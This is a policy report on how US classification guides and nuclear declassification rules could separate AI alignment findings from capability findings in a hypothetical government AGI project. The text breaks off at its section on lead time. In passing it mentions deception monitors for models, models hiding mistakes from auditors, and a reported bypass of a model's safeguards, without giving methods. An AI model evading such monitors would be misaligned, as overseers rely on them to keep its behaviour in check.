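# Security classification guides that separate alignment knowledge from capability knowledge

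## What a security classification guide is and how it is written

A security classification guide is a written record of which facts about a secret program need protection, at what level of secrecy, why and for how long. US government agencies write such guides for aircraft, military operations, intelligence work and research projects. Most people who use a guide have no authority to decide for themselves what is secret. An engineer writing a test report, for example, looks up each fact's level in the guide and marks the report to match.

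Suppose the program builds advanced AI. Some of its researchers' findings would help anyone make AI systems safer, and others would help a rival build stronger ones. The officials in charge might want to go line by line, releasing the safety findings and withholding the rest. Whether they could do so depends partly on the science and partly on the rules for writing classification guides, which are public and detailed in the United States.

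This report uses several terms from AI research. Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its developers and users intend, and of detecting when it does not. A capability is something a system can do, such as writing software or finding a flaw in it. A model is the trained network of numbers at the core of a modern AI system, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside it while it produces an answer. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Post-training is the further training that developers give a model, after it has learned from a large body of data, to shape its behavior and improve its skills.

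Alignment knowledge is knowledge that helps with alignment. Capability knowledge helps someone build or run a system that does more, or does the same more cheaply. An attacker would also want vulnerability knowledge, which covers the weaknesses of a system or its safeguards.

### A government AGI project

In this report's hypothetical setting, the US government runs or controls a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Private companies do most of this work today. A centralized project would bring their researchers, computers and methods under one security regime, and a result that a company might once have published in a blog post would need a classification decision before release.

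In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its annual report that Congress fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The specific actions it listed covered contracting authority, funding and priority for supplies, but not the publication of safety findings. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast a government project by 2027 or 2028 in *Situational Awareness* (2024), and urged the laboratories to guard their algorithmic methods much more tightly in the meantime. If Congress funded a project on the commission's terms, the rules for releasing safety findings would still be undecided when it started, and the people drafting the classification guide would decide many of them.

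### What the government can classify

Most classified information in the United States comes under Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, provides the text as *Classified National Security Information* (2009). The order was still in force in August 2026, when ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, cited it in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of the classification rules. A separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, covers nuclear weapons information.

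Officials choose among three classification levels according to the harm they can reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The Department of Defense (now also the Department of War) explains these phrases in Manual 5200.45, *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025). Losing Confidential information might leave an organization unable to perform one or more of its primary functions. Losing Secret information would leave it unable to perform a significant proportion of them, and losing Top Secret information would be catastrophic. In the manual's examples from science and technology, the compromise of "significant" developments points to Secret, and the release of "state-of-the-art" developments "vital to national security" points to Top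 Secret. Much of what a frontier AI project produced would be state of the art, so officials would have to decide whether it was Top Secret mainly by judging whether it was vital to national security.

Original classification is the initial decision that a piece of information must be kept secret. Only an original classification authority can make it. The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials designated by the President have this authority and can delegate it in writing. Everyone else who marks documents does derivative classification, which means carrying over an authority's decisions from a guide or an earlier document. If they draw on several sources, they must apply the longest classification period among them.

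In an AI project, a contractor's researchers would often see a new result before any authority had decided whether to classify it. Under the order, a contractor who believes that new information needs classification must protect it as if it were classified and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

Under the order as ISOO publishes it, the authority can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced, and only if it falls into one of eight categories. The authority must also expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe that damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify the information, it stays unclassified.

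Under the present arrangement, the condition about ownership and control leaves research that a company funds itself and does for its own purposes outside the order, unless the government gains control of the information. This is true however dangerous officials may think the information is. If the same researchers moved into a government project, nearly everything they wrote down would meet the condition.

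Section 1.4 of the order lists eight permitted reasons for classification: (a) military plans, weapons and operations; (b) foreign government information; (c) intelligence activities, sources and methods, and cryptology; (d) foreign relations; (e) scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security; (f) government programs for safeguarding nuclear materials or facilities; (g) the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, projects and protective services that bear on national security; and (h) weapons of mass destruction. The reasons likely to apply to AI research are (e) and (g). Neither helps much in separating alignment knowledge from capability knowledge, because (e) covers both and (g) puts strengths and weaknesses under one heading.

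Officials are not allowed to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. That exclusion would probably cover a general mathematical result about how neural networks learn. It would be less likely to cover a finding about the project's own model, because the government would have set up the project for national security reasons.

No one may classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection.

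ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), the order's implementing rule, does not require an official to describe the damage in writing when deciding to classify information. The official must be able to provide a written description later if somebody challenges the decision or demands access to the information. DoD, however, asks for a short statement of the damage with every classified line in its guides from the start.

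### From the state of the art to a list

DoD sets out thirteen steps for writing a guide. The drafters first read the manual, then confirm that the information is eligible for classification and search the Defense Technical Information Center's index of existing guides. They search the index because one authority cannot originally classify what another has already classified, and because conflicting rulings from two programs on the same fact will confuse people who work on both.

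The drafters then survey the state of the art, because DoD holds that nobody can make a reasonable classification decision about science or technology without knowing who is working in the field, what they have achieved, and what they are attempting. The drafters find out what is in the open literature, American and foreign, and what researchers in the United States and in friendly and unfriendly countries know but have not published. They also estimate how much foreigners know about the unpublished American work.

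This is manageable for an aircraft, but for AI it would be harder to do and much harder to keep current, because companies, universities and foreign laboratories would be working on many of the same problems as the project. A training method could be exclusive to the project when the drafters did their survey and common by the time they printed the guide.

After the survey, the drafters review the subject as a whole to identify the national advantage, which is whatever the project does or seeks to do that benefits the United States. They tie each decision to classify to one or more of eleven factors. These include performance, exclusive US knowledge, vulnerabilities and countermeasures, manufacturing technology, and lead time, which is how long a rival would need to reach the same result without the disclosure. The bare fact that the government is interested in something, or possesses it,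 can also be an advantage worth protecting.

An appendix to the manual breaks the factors down into questions. On performance, the drafters consider what the system does better, faster or cheaper than similar systems, whether stating its performance publicly would spur a foreign country to a similar effort, and whether the government would do better to advertise that performance as a show of force.

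The questions all concern advantage to the United States and ways of losing it. None of the thirteen steps requires the drafters to weigh what other people would gain from publication. This is a serious gap for an AI project that wants to share its safety work, because a method for detecting when a model is being deceptive might be valuable to every laboratory in the world. Officials could still release the method on the ground that its disclosure would do no damage they could describe. Or they might argue that the United States is safer when foreign developers can also control their systems, which would bring the benefit to others into the assessment of damage. Either way, the drafters would have to supply the reasoning themselves.

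The analysis yields a list of elements of information. An element is the smallest item that gets its own decision in a guide, such as a fact, a parameter or a method. DoD wants elements to be clear and specific because users will interpret vague ones for themselves, and some will protect too much while others protect too little. An unmodified commercial product cannot be listed as classified, even when it is a critical part of a secret system, although its association with that system may reveal sensitive information. For example, the project could not classify the design of a chip that anyone can buy, but it might be able to classify the fact that it uses that chip for a particular job.

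Each classified element gets one of the eight reasons for classification, a level and a duration. The duration depends on how long the information will stay sensitive, not on its level, so a Top Secret fact can expire before a Confidential one. Under ISOO's implementing rule, officials look for a date or event less than ten years away when the sensitivity will lapse. If they cannot find one, they ordinarily set ten years, and if ten years is too short, they can set up to 25. Only the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can start with a longer duration, up to 75 years.

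Each element must have a single classification level. DoD forbids ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret" and the phrase "at a minimum". A range leaves the decision to the person the guide is meant to instruct. If the right level depends on how much detail a document contains, the drafters split the element and give each version its own line. This rule would matter early in an AI project. A hurried committee could easily agree on "Safety research: Unclassified to Secret", which would not tell a researcher how to classify a draft paper.

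For most of the rest of the process, the drafters consult subject experts, likely users and the local security office, and coordinate with other organizations that hold similar information. When a program spans several organizations, DoD allows a core guide to which each organization adds its own annex. An official with jurisdiction over all of them signs the core guide. This arrangement would suit an AGI project with a computing site in one agency and a testing team in another. If a decision cannot wait, an authority can issue interim guidance in a memorandum and must add it to the guide within a year.

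### What an entry looks like

A guide opens with a cover, a foreword and a general section. The general section lists the office to contact with questions and gives the procedures for challenging a classification, releasing information to the public and disclosing it to foreign governments. The classification tables follow. DoD prescribes columns for the element of information, its classification, the reason, the declassification date, any limits on who may receive it, any category of controlled unclassified information, and remarks. The tables also list unclassified elements to show users the limits of the protection.

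Three short statements appear under every classified line. "Value" explains why the information is protected at that level. "Damage" describes the harm to national security that a leak would cause. "Unclassified" gives the user a way to discuss the subject openly, or reads "N/A" if there is none.

One of the manual's examples, written for intelligence agencies, applies fairly directly to AI. It classifies intelligence that reveals sources or methods beyond what academia and the private sector use, or beyond what the national security community has acknowledged. The example lists the value of secrecy as protecting a technical advantage, and the damage from disclosure as adversaries adopting similar technology or adjusting their concealment to defeat it. The unclassified statement is only that the agency seeks to use new and emerging technologies. As outside researchers catch up, a method may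 no longer fit the description of what is classified, though an official still has to notice.

The sample below is invented. It shows one classified element beside the closely related unclassified element, with DoD's columns shown as rows.

| Field | Element 1a | Element 1b |
|---|---|---|
| Element of information | The fact that the project trains its own large AI models | The total amount of computation in the project's largest training run |
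| Classification | Unclassified | Secret |
| Reason | (blank) | 1.4(e) |
| Declassification date | (blank) | When a developer outside the project publishes a figure for a run at least as large, or December 1, 2031, whichever is sooner |
| Dissemination control | None | NOFORN (no release to foreign nationals) |
| Controlled unclassified information | None | (blank) |
| Remarks | For any figure on scale, see 1b | Covers exact figures, estimates, and charts from which a reader could work out the figure |
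| Value | (not required) | The figure shows how large a training effort the United States can mount |
| Damage | (not required) | A rival could set its own budget and construction plans by the figure and catch up sooner |
| Unclassified | (not required) | "The project trains large AI models on government-controlled computers" |

The ban on ranges requires splitting the subject into 1a and 1b. The declassification line has both an event and a date because DoD wants a fixed limit in case the event never happens. A researcher who had mentioned the size of the training run in passing in a paper on detecting deception would learn from this entry that she has to remove the number. The entry also gives her a sentence to put in its place. It doesn't cover the detection method itself, so she would need another line of the guide for that.

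### Controls that are easy to confuse with classification

Controlled unclassified information is unclassified information that law or policy still restricts. DoD's drafters identify it as they write a guide and give it a column in the guide's table. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* reports that the department wants legislation to let the defense secretary withhold such information from people who request records under those laws, which suggests that the restriction is currently weaker than classification in that respect. If Congress agrees, the secretary could use this label to withhold safety findings even if a guide listed them as unclassified.

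An "Unclassified" marking also does not give permission to publish. DoD treats public release as a separate decision, and even declassified information must go through a review before release. Officials who wanted to publish their alignment research would therefore need both a guide that left it unclassified and a release office that cleared it reasonably fast.

Export control instead restricts who may receive a technology, regardless of who owns it. The US government used it against two AI models in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government directed the company on June 12 to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. The directive gave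 no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. The lawyers writing there knew of no earlier case in which the government had used export controls on a particular frontier model. *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, describes the directive as the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models. The department soon lifted the controls and the models were back, as Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reported on July 1.

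This happened without any information being classified. The models were a private company's commercial products, and an official could not have classified them without first bringing the information under government ownership or control. Export control did not require that step and took effect within an evening. But it came with no list of elements and no written account of which facts about the bypass Anthropic's researchers could discuss. A classification guide is slower and covers only what the government owns or controls, but the people bound by it can look up what they may say.

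### Public guidance on frontier AI so far

In 2026 the government took at least one step toward classifying knowledge about frontier AI. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't list the classified elements, so a reader cannot tell whether the test questions, the scores, the threshold or all of these are secret. A classification guide would have to specify which of them are.

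On October 5, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a Pentagon pilot of AI tools that help staff classify and declassify documents. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the system could become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions if the pilot meets its goals. According to an earlier Air Force notice, hundreds of officials with original classification authority relied on outdated programs, and frequent overclassification was one result. By late November the department was rolling out the system, as reported in Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). Such tools might help staff apply a guide for AI research more consistently, but they do not determine what the guide should protect.

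Neither document lists which findings about frontier AI are classified. A guide that does so may already exist. The lack of a published one is poor evidence either way, because DoD does not authorize the public release of its guides, even unclassified ones. DoD reasons that many harmless entries, read together, can point to what a program most needs to protect.

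## How nuclear classification rules separate safety from weapon design

The United States has sorted publishable nuclear knowledge from secret nuclear knowledge since 1945, and its current rules for doing so are public. They appear in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), 10 CFR Part 1045. The rules govern Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that comes under the Atomic Energy Act rather than an executive order.

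Congress defined Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. Because this definition covers power stations as well as bombs, officials mostly separate safety from weapon design afterwards, when they decide which data to release.

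### The order of decision

Section 1045.70 describes how the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification decides, for the whole government, whether new information is Restricted Data. The information must fit the definition, and the director must reasonably expect its unauthorized release to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The director checks a list of prohibitions, then considers two lists of presumptions, and then weighs seven criteria.

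Most of the prohibitions match those in Executive Order 13526, such as the ban on using secrecy to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment. The nuclear rules add a ban on withholding information "bearing solely on the physical environment or public or worker health and safety". Suppose a survey finds solvent in the groundwater near a plant that makes weapons material. The director cannot classify the survey, even if an adversary would like to read it. If the survey also contains figures that would let a reader work out how much material the plant produced, it no longer bears solely on the environment, and the director goes on to the presumptions.

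A presumption is a starting rule for a subject area. The regulation says that it holds "as a rule, but not necessarily in every case", and that anyone arguing for a different result should begin from it. The Department of Energy used to require a separate justification for exceptions, along with an annual report, but dropped both requirements in 2018. The preamble to its final rule, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), explains that the director would justify any exception when applying the criteria, and that the department had received only one request for the annual report since 1997. An AI project would do better to keep the written reasons, because its presumptions would be new and researchers would need to see how often officials departed from them.

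The first criterion is whether the information is so widely known, or so apparent to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would damage the classification system's credibility. Four others concern whether release would cause harm by jeopardizing US weapons (including by aiding countermeasures), significantly helping potential adversaries who want nuclear weapons or materials, helping terrorists, or damaging foreign relations. Under the last two, the director considers whether release would benefit the public welfare, including public discussion, education and economic growth, and whether it would help a government program by cutting costs or improving public acceptance. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) already included both benefits in its list of six criteria.

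These two criteria cover what DoD's thirteen steps leave out, and they are probably the part of the nuclear procedure most worth copying. However, the regulation assigns them no weights, so an official can acknowledge a large public benefit and still classify the information. Neither criterion explicitly includes the benefit of making somebody else's reactors or weapons safer. A guide for AI would need to add an equivalent, perhaps "whether publication would help developers outside the project detect or prevent dangerous behavior in their own systems".

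### What the two lists release and withhold

Section 1045.80 (*What are the classification and declassification presumptions?*), last amended in November 2023, lists six areas that officials presume to be Restricted Data and fourteen that they presume to be unclassified. The regulation prints the two lists one after the other, but they are arranged by subject below.

| Subject | Presumed Restricted Data | Presumed unclassified |
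|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | Detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives, including retired ones | The fact that weapons use safety features, such as insensitive high explosives and fire-resistant pits |
| Weaknesses | Vulnerabilities of US weapons to sabotage, countermeasures or unauthorized use | (none) |
| Performance | Deployments, yields and capabilities of specific weapons | Generic weapons effects; the fact, time, place and yield range of US tests |
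| Properties of materials | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion that are "principally useful only for" weapon design and analysis | Properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys and compounds at standard temperature and pressure |
| Making nuclear material | Details of critical steps or components | General descriptions and theory of operation; types of waste; total inventories, production rates and reprocessing technology, within limits; the simple presence of a material at a department site |
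| Reactors | Features of military reactors "not common to or required for" civilian power reactors | Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except uranium enrichment |
| Science | (none) | Basic science; magnetic confinement fusion; uranium and thorium ores |
| Health and environment | (none) | Information "solely relating to" public and worker health and safety or environmental quality |

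The entry on safety features releases only the fact that American weapons have them. These features include insensitive high explosive, which is hard to set off by accident, and the fire-resistant pit, a weapon core built to contain its plutonium in a fire. Instructions for building them would fall under detailed designs, and ways of defeating them would fall under vulnerabilities.

Protection against unauthorized use is the nuclear problem most like alignment, because in both cases engineers want a powerful system to do only what the people responsible for it intend. The nuclear presumptions keep weaknesses in that protection secret but allow far more disclosure about radiation, waste and harm to workers or neighbors. An AI project could cite them as a precedent for telling the public about hazards, but they offer much weaker support for publishing the engineering that makes a system safe.

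### Five drafting devices

The wording of the lists is useful even where the results are not. Drafters of an AI guide could borrow five devices from it.

The entry on safety features separates a fact from its details, which would be easy to do for AI. A hypothetical guide might leave unclassified "the fact that the project monitors its models for signs of deception" and classify how the monitor works. Congress and the public would learn that the monitor exists, but other laboratories could not build one from that sentence, and helping them is a large part of the reason for releasing alignment knowledge. Sometimes the bare fact is the most valuable secret. *Security Classification of Information*, a history and manual by the classification specialist Arvin Quist, treats the bombing of Hiroshima as the first major declassification of the atomic project, because it showed every other country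 that a fission bomb would work. Similarly, if the project discovered that an unfashionable training method produced a large jump in ability, announcing that it worked would save rivals much of the search.

Under the phrase "principally useful only for", a finding's main use determines whether it is classified. Anyone invoking the phrase has to survey the finding's other uses, which is good discipline. But "principally" allows some other uses and "only" seems to allow none, so a drafter should choose one of those words. The bigger difficulty in AI is that methods for making a model more capable usually serve medicine, commerce and weapons work alike, so few have a main use that would justify secrecy. The test works better for deciding what to leave unclassified. A guide could presume that a method is unclassified if it is principally useful for detecting misbehavior in models, and officials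 could check that claim by looking at how people use the method.

A feature of a military reactor is not presumed secret if civilian power reactors commonly have it or require it. A similar rule could work well for AI while a large commercial industry exists. The project would not presume that ordinary techniques companies already use should be classified, and more techniques would lose that presumption as the companies advanced. The rule would work badly if the government brought most of the leading companies into the project, because little would be left for comparison. The "required for" test is more useful for safety, because officials could release a new safeguard that is not yet common on the ground that commercial systems need it to operate safely.

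The phrase "solely relating to" health and safety is the strongest of the devices, because it appears among the prohibitions as well as the presumptions. It is also the least likely to help with AI. A record of a worker's radiation dose can usually be separated from the design of the weapon he was building, but an explanation of why a model deceives its users also describes how the model works, so it would rarely concern safety alone. If a guide protected only pure safety information, a reviewer could deny protection to nearly any alignment paper by pointing to one sentence about the model's abilities.

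Even in the nuclear field, officials did not always keep a commitment to release health information. The committee that wrote the first declassification policy recommended releasing all medical research unless there was another reason to withhold it. According to Quist, in 1947 and 1948 program officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the wartime project, directed classification staff not to declassify documents about radiation experiments on people, partly because of public relations and possible lawsuits. The present prohibitions would forbid withholding documents for either reason, but a researcher outside the secret program would still have trouble finding out that officials had done so.

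Finally, the regulation lets officials give a range instead of an exact value. They can describe a nuclear test as "less than 20 kilotons" or "20-150 kilotons", a kiloton being the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT. DoD's ban on ranges applies to classification levels and would not prevent an AI guide from using ranges for numbers. The project might publish the size of a training run to the nearest power of ten, or report that a deception detector catches between 80 and 90 percent of cases. Outsiders could then judge whether the detector was worth having, but they would still need exact settings to rebuild it, so a range is more useful for reporting a safety result than for sharing the method behind it.

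The width of the range is a matter of judgment. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who helped run the early declassification program, described the arguments in *Physics Today* in November 1950. Reviewers debated whether a project measurement of a nuclear constant accurate to within two percent should stay secret if scientists had measured it to within ten percent before the project. They also worried that publishing the number under the project's name would mark it as the officially accepted value. A table of AI test scores could raise the same worry, since a rival may already have a rough estimate and need only confirmation.

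### The Smyth Report and the first guide

Officials worked out many of these ideas within a year of the first atomic bombs. In August 1945, within three days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the government released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a general account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Smyth said he was writing for engineers and scientists who could inform their fellow citizens about national policy. The report also had a security purpose. By showing project staff what they could discuss, it made the remaining secrets easier to keep.

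Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to the project's head, General Leslie Groves, had drawn up rules for what the report could contain. According to Quist, each piece of information had to pass three tests, and each test could be passed in either of two ways.

- It was important to a reasonable understanding of the project, or it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
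- Competent scientists already generally knew it, or they could deduce or guess it from existing knowledge and the fact that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs, or a team of fifteen competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

Quist says that information had to pass all three tests, but the text he quotes has "or" between the test of existing knowledge and the test of rediscovery. If passing either of those two was enough, Smyth could have included a useful finding that nobody would guess, provided fifteen people could reproduce it within a year. If Quist is right, he would have had to leave that finding out. Drafters of an AI guide should resolve this kind of ambiguity before anyone has to apply the guide.

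On either reading, the rules excluded the actual construction of a bomb. Smyth later recalled, in an article published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that Tolman checked the final draft against the criteria paragraph by paragraph.

The rediscovery test carries over to AI better than most modern wording. Reviewers can use it to estimate lead time because it fixes the number of people, their seniority, their equipment and the time allowed. An AI version would have to replace the college laboratory with a stated amount of computing power, because many results that a large company could reproduce in a week are beyond a university's budget. If AI systems did part of the research, fifteen people would no longer represent a fixed amount of effort. Reviewers would have to update the test often, but they could argue about specific numbers.

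In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a policy for the rest of the project's information. Tolman's committee, whose members included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, weighed the advancement of science and technology against damage to military security, the country's position in international discussions and its patents. The committee doubted that concealing science could make the country safer in the long run. It accepted that close control might be sensible if war were likely within five or ten years, but thought it would leave the country disastrously weak in perhaps twenty.

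The committee sorted topics into three classes, and Manley gives examples of each. It recommended immediately releasing elementary chain reactor theory, much instrumentation, and health studies, including those from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It wanted to withhold weapon designs, stockpile figures and production data until the threat of atomic war had really diminished. The middle class covered information that was valuable to science or industry but also bore directly on weapons or production, such as the nuclear characteristics of certain isotopes. Its release date would depend on international events.

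Much alignment knowledge would probably belong in a middle class too. The committee accepted that information in its middle class was both science and weaponry, and focused on when to release it. An AI project could treat a method that improves both safety and capability the same way, and base the timing of release on how much lead time it expected to lose.

President Truman approved the policy, and the first declassification guide followed on March 30, 1946. At first the Army applied it rigidly and, according to Quist, would not allow publication of any item the guide did not specifically list as unclassified. Several scientists objected, saying the guide gave broad direction and left details to expert reviewers, whose judgment soon became an essential part of the process. An AI guide that released only the safety topics on its list would have the same problem, because the list would not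 include the newest methods.

By the end of 1946 the reviewers had released about 500 documents. Many scientists outside the project dismissed that as insignificant, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history by the Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. Output rose after the commission recognized unclassified fields of research in 1948 and let laboratory directors release papers in them without central review. Manley reports that sixty percent of 1,250 papers released in 1949 never went through the central office. He described research in these fields as "born declassified". The commission could allow this because whole areas of chemistry and physics were unlikely to contain secrets. An AI project might find a few such areas, for instance the mathematics of how networks learn, but each paper on the project's own models would still need review.

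Congress had meanwhile tried to write a general dividing line into law. Quist recounts that Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, in December 1945, would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted "related technical information". Legislators found the boundary too hard to draw. The Act they passed in 1946 put nearly everything under control and left officials to release it gradually. The Department of Energy later reported that officials had declassified all the basic science by 1953 and all the information on civilian nuclear power by 1959. A government that could not agree on a line between alignment and capability might also restrict nearly everything and release it gradually, and a seven-year delay would make most AI safety research useless.

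### Fusion, where the line ran through one field

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Researchers trying to generate electricity from it mostly use one of two approaches. Magnetic confinement holds hot gas in place with magnetic fields. Inertial confinement crushes a small pellet of fuel, often with lasers, so quickly that the fuel burns before it can fly apart. A hydrogen bomb also depends on compressing fusion fuel, so inertial confinement shares much more physics with weapon design than magnetic confinement does.

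In August 1957 the United States and Britain announced that they were declassifying all research on controlled fusion. Powerful lasers later brought part of the field close to weapons work. The Atomic Energy Commission's *WNP-35 Classification Bulletin Lasers and Thermonuclear Burn* (1970), a notice to users of the commission's guides, was meant to separate unclassified fusion research from classified work. Compressing or confining hot gas purely with electromagnetic fields was unclassified. Laser experiments that used external inertial confinement, in which the pressure comes from accelerating or slowing condensed matter, were Secret. So were calculations and experiments "aimed at achieving a pure fusion nuclear explosion".

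A physicist could apply the line between magnetic and inertial methods by looking at the apparatus. The test of aim is weaker, because two groups could run the same calculation for different purposes, and readers could use a published result for their own purposes whatever the author had intended. People drafting AI classification guides should be wary of classifying research by what it is "aimed at", because almost any capability paper can state a safety aim in its first paragraph.

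The bulletin also states, ambiguously, that confinement by unheated fuel "may not be classified", which could mean either that nobody is allowed to classify it or that it is possibly unclassified. A cross-reference to another entry suggests that the drafters meant the second, but a user in a hurry could easily have read it as a ban on classification.

The commission revised its laser fusion guidance in 1974, and in the early 1990s the Department of Energy declassified much of its laboratory work on inertial fusion. The department's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* covers controlled thermonuclear reactors in the chapter on reactors and inertial confinement in a separate chapter. Section 1045.80 still treats magnetic and inertial confinement differently. Magnetic confinement is on the unclassified list, but inertial confinement is on neither the unclassified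 nor the classified list, so officials have to judge a new finding about it by the other presumptions and the seven criteria.

Drafters of an AI guide could likewise leave a disputed field, perhaps interpretability, off both lists. They would also have to decide what to do if a field they had already released produced something dangerous. According to Quist, officials used to read the Atomic Energy Act as forbidding them to reclassify anything they had declassified. The present regulation lets the director classify new information in a declassified area, unless that information has already spread widely in the open literature. An AI guide that declared a safety field open would need a similar provision, and researchers would reasonably want to know how often officials meant to use it.

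### The statute and the scarce material

The nuclear rules depend on two things outside their text that an AI guide would lack. One is a statute that covers private information. Under section 1045.90, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private person produced without a government contract. The decision must be in writing, and neither official can delegate it. The department must announce the decision in the Federal Register but need not reveal any details. It first used this procedure in June 2001, for SILEX, a private process that separates isotopes with lasers.

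Restricted Data is also "born classified", meaning it is controlled from the moment someone creates it. Quist points out that a person without a clearance could therefore produce Restricted Data and have no right to possess it. He doubts that the Act lets an official decide whether new information should enter the category, rather than only whether to release it afterwards. The current regulation partly accommodates this by treating new information within the definition as classified until the director rules on it.

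The government has rarely used this authority. In March 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, and they did. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction against *The Progressive* magazine over another article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

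Executive Order 13526 does not cover a company's independent work, so a method could be classified Secret inside an AI project while a company that found it separately could publish it. Congress could pass a law for AI similar to the Atomic Energy Act, but a definition as broad as that of Restricted Data would cover much ordinary commercial software. A narrower definition would have to specify the line that McMahon's draft could not.

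A physical limit also supports this separation. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon from published knowledge without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to produce. Officials presume that civilian reactor technology is unclassified, but they make an exception for uranium enrichment because it is one way to obtain weapons material. When Congress revised the Act in 1954 to let the United States help other countries build reactors, it relied on safeguards to stop them from diverting the material to weapons. Manley's colleagues disagreed about whether data on plutonium was worth releasing, since outside scientists could not get any plutonium.

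A nuclear guide can release the theory of how an enrichment plant operates because the reader would still have to build the plant. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced computer chips, but private companies in several countries already own large numbers of them. A general description of a training method may be most of what an AI company needs, because it has the computers and staff to work out the rest.

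## Tests for telling alignment knowledge from capability knowledge

Someone with a published nuclear weapon design still needs a material such as plutonium to build the weapon. AI has no equivalent barrier, so a guide for an AI project has to specify which knowledge to restrict. Officials could classify a finding by the purpose of the research, its subject, how much lead time would be lost by releasing it, or the overall effect of its release, but each test works well for only some findings.

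### Purpose

Under a purpose test, officials release research done to make AI systems safer and withhold research done to make them more capable. The test is most useful before any results exist, when a reviewer knows little except what each team is trying to do. If one team proposes to study whether models hide mistakes from auditors and another proposes to halve the cost of training, it would be sensible to start by treating the auditing study as probably releasable and the cost study as probably secret.

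The purpose test has the same weakness as the test of aim in the 1970 laser fusion bulletin, because once there are results, readers can use them for purposes the author did not have. GPQA is a benchmark, a fixed set of graduate-level science questions for comparing models. Its creators hoped it would support experiments in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, instead used GPQA as one of their two measures of what models know. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, concluded that many methods developed for scalable oversight with such datasets were really ways of improving general performance. A guide that released all work done for the sake of oversight would release those methods too.

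Ren and colleagues also describe "safety by association", in which people treat work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Researchers in a secret project who wanted to publish would have an extra reason to call their work safety research.

### Subject matter

A subject-matter test is quicker to apply, because the guide lists topics and a reviewer only has to recognize them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) covers many topics that such a list might include. It distinguishes misuse, in which a user deliberately gets a system to cause harm, from misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Its measures against misuse include training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use them, and giving dangerous capabilities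 only to vetted users. Its measures against misalignment include better oversight during training, with monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if that fails.

The test works well for vetting users. A procedure for checking customers before giving them a model with advanced biological skills would not help a rival train a stronger model, and any developer could adopt it.

The same document shows how the test fails. Shah and colleagues put mistakes, in which a system causes harm without realizing it, in a separate category, and the first remedy they list is to improve the system's capabilities. A guide that left "preventing AI mistakes" unclassified because it sounded like a safety topic could allow the release of some of the project's most valuable capability research. Oversight has a similar problem. Shah and colleagues do not expect people alone to supervise sufficiently powerful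 systems, so they plan to use AI for part of the supervision, and a method for training a better AI supervisor may also work for training a better model.

### Lead time

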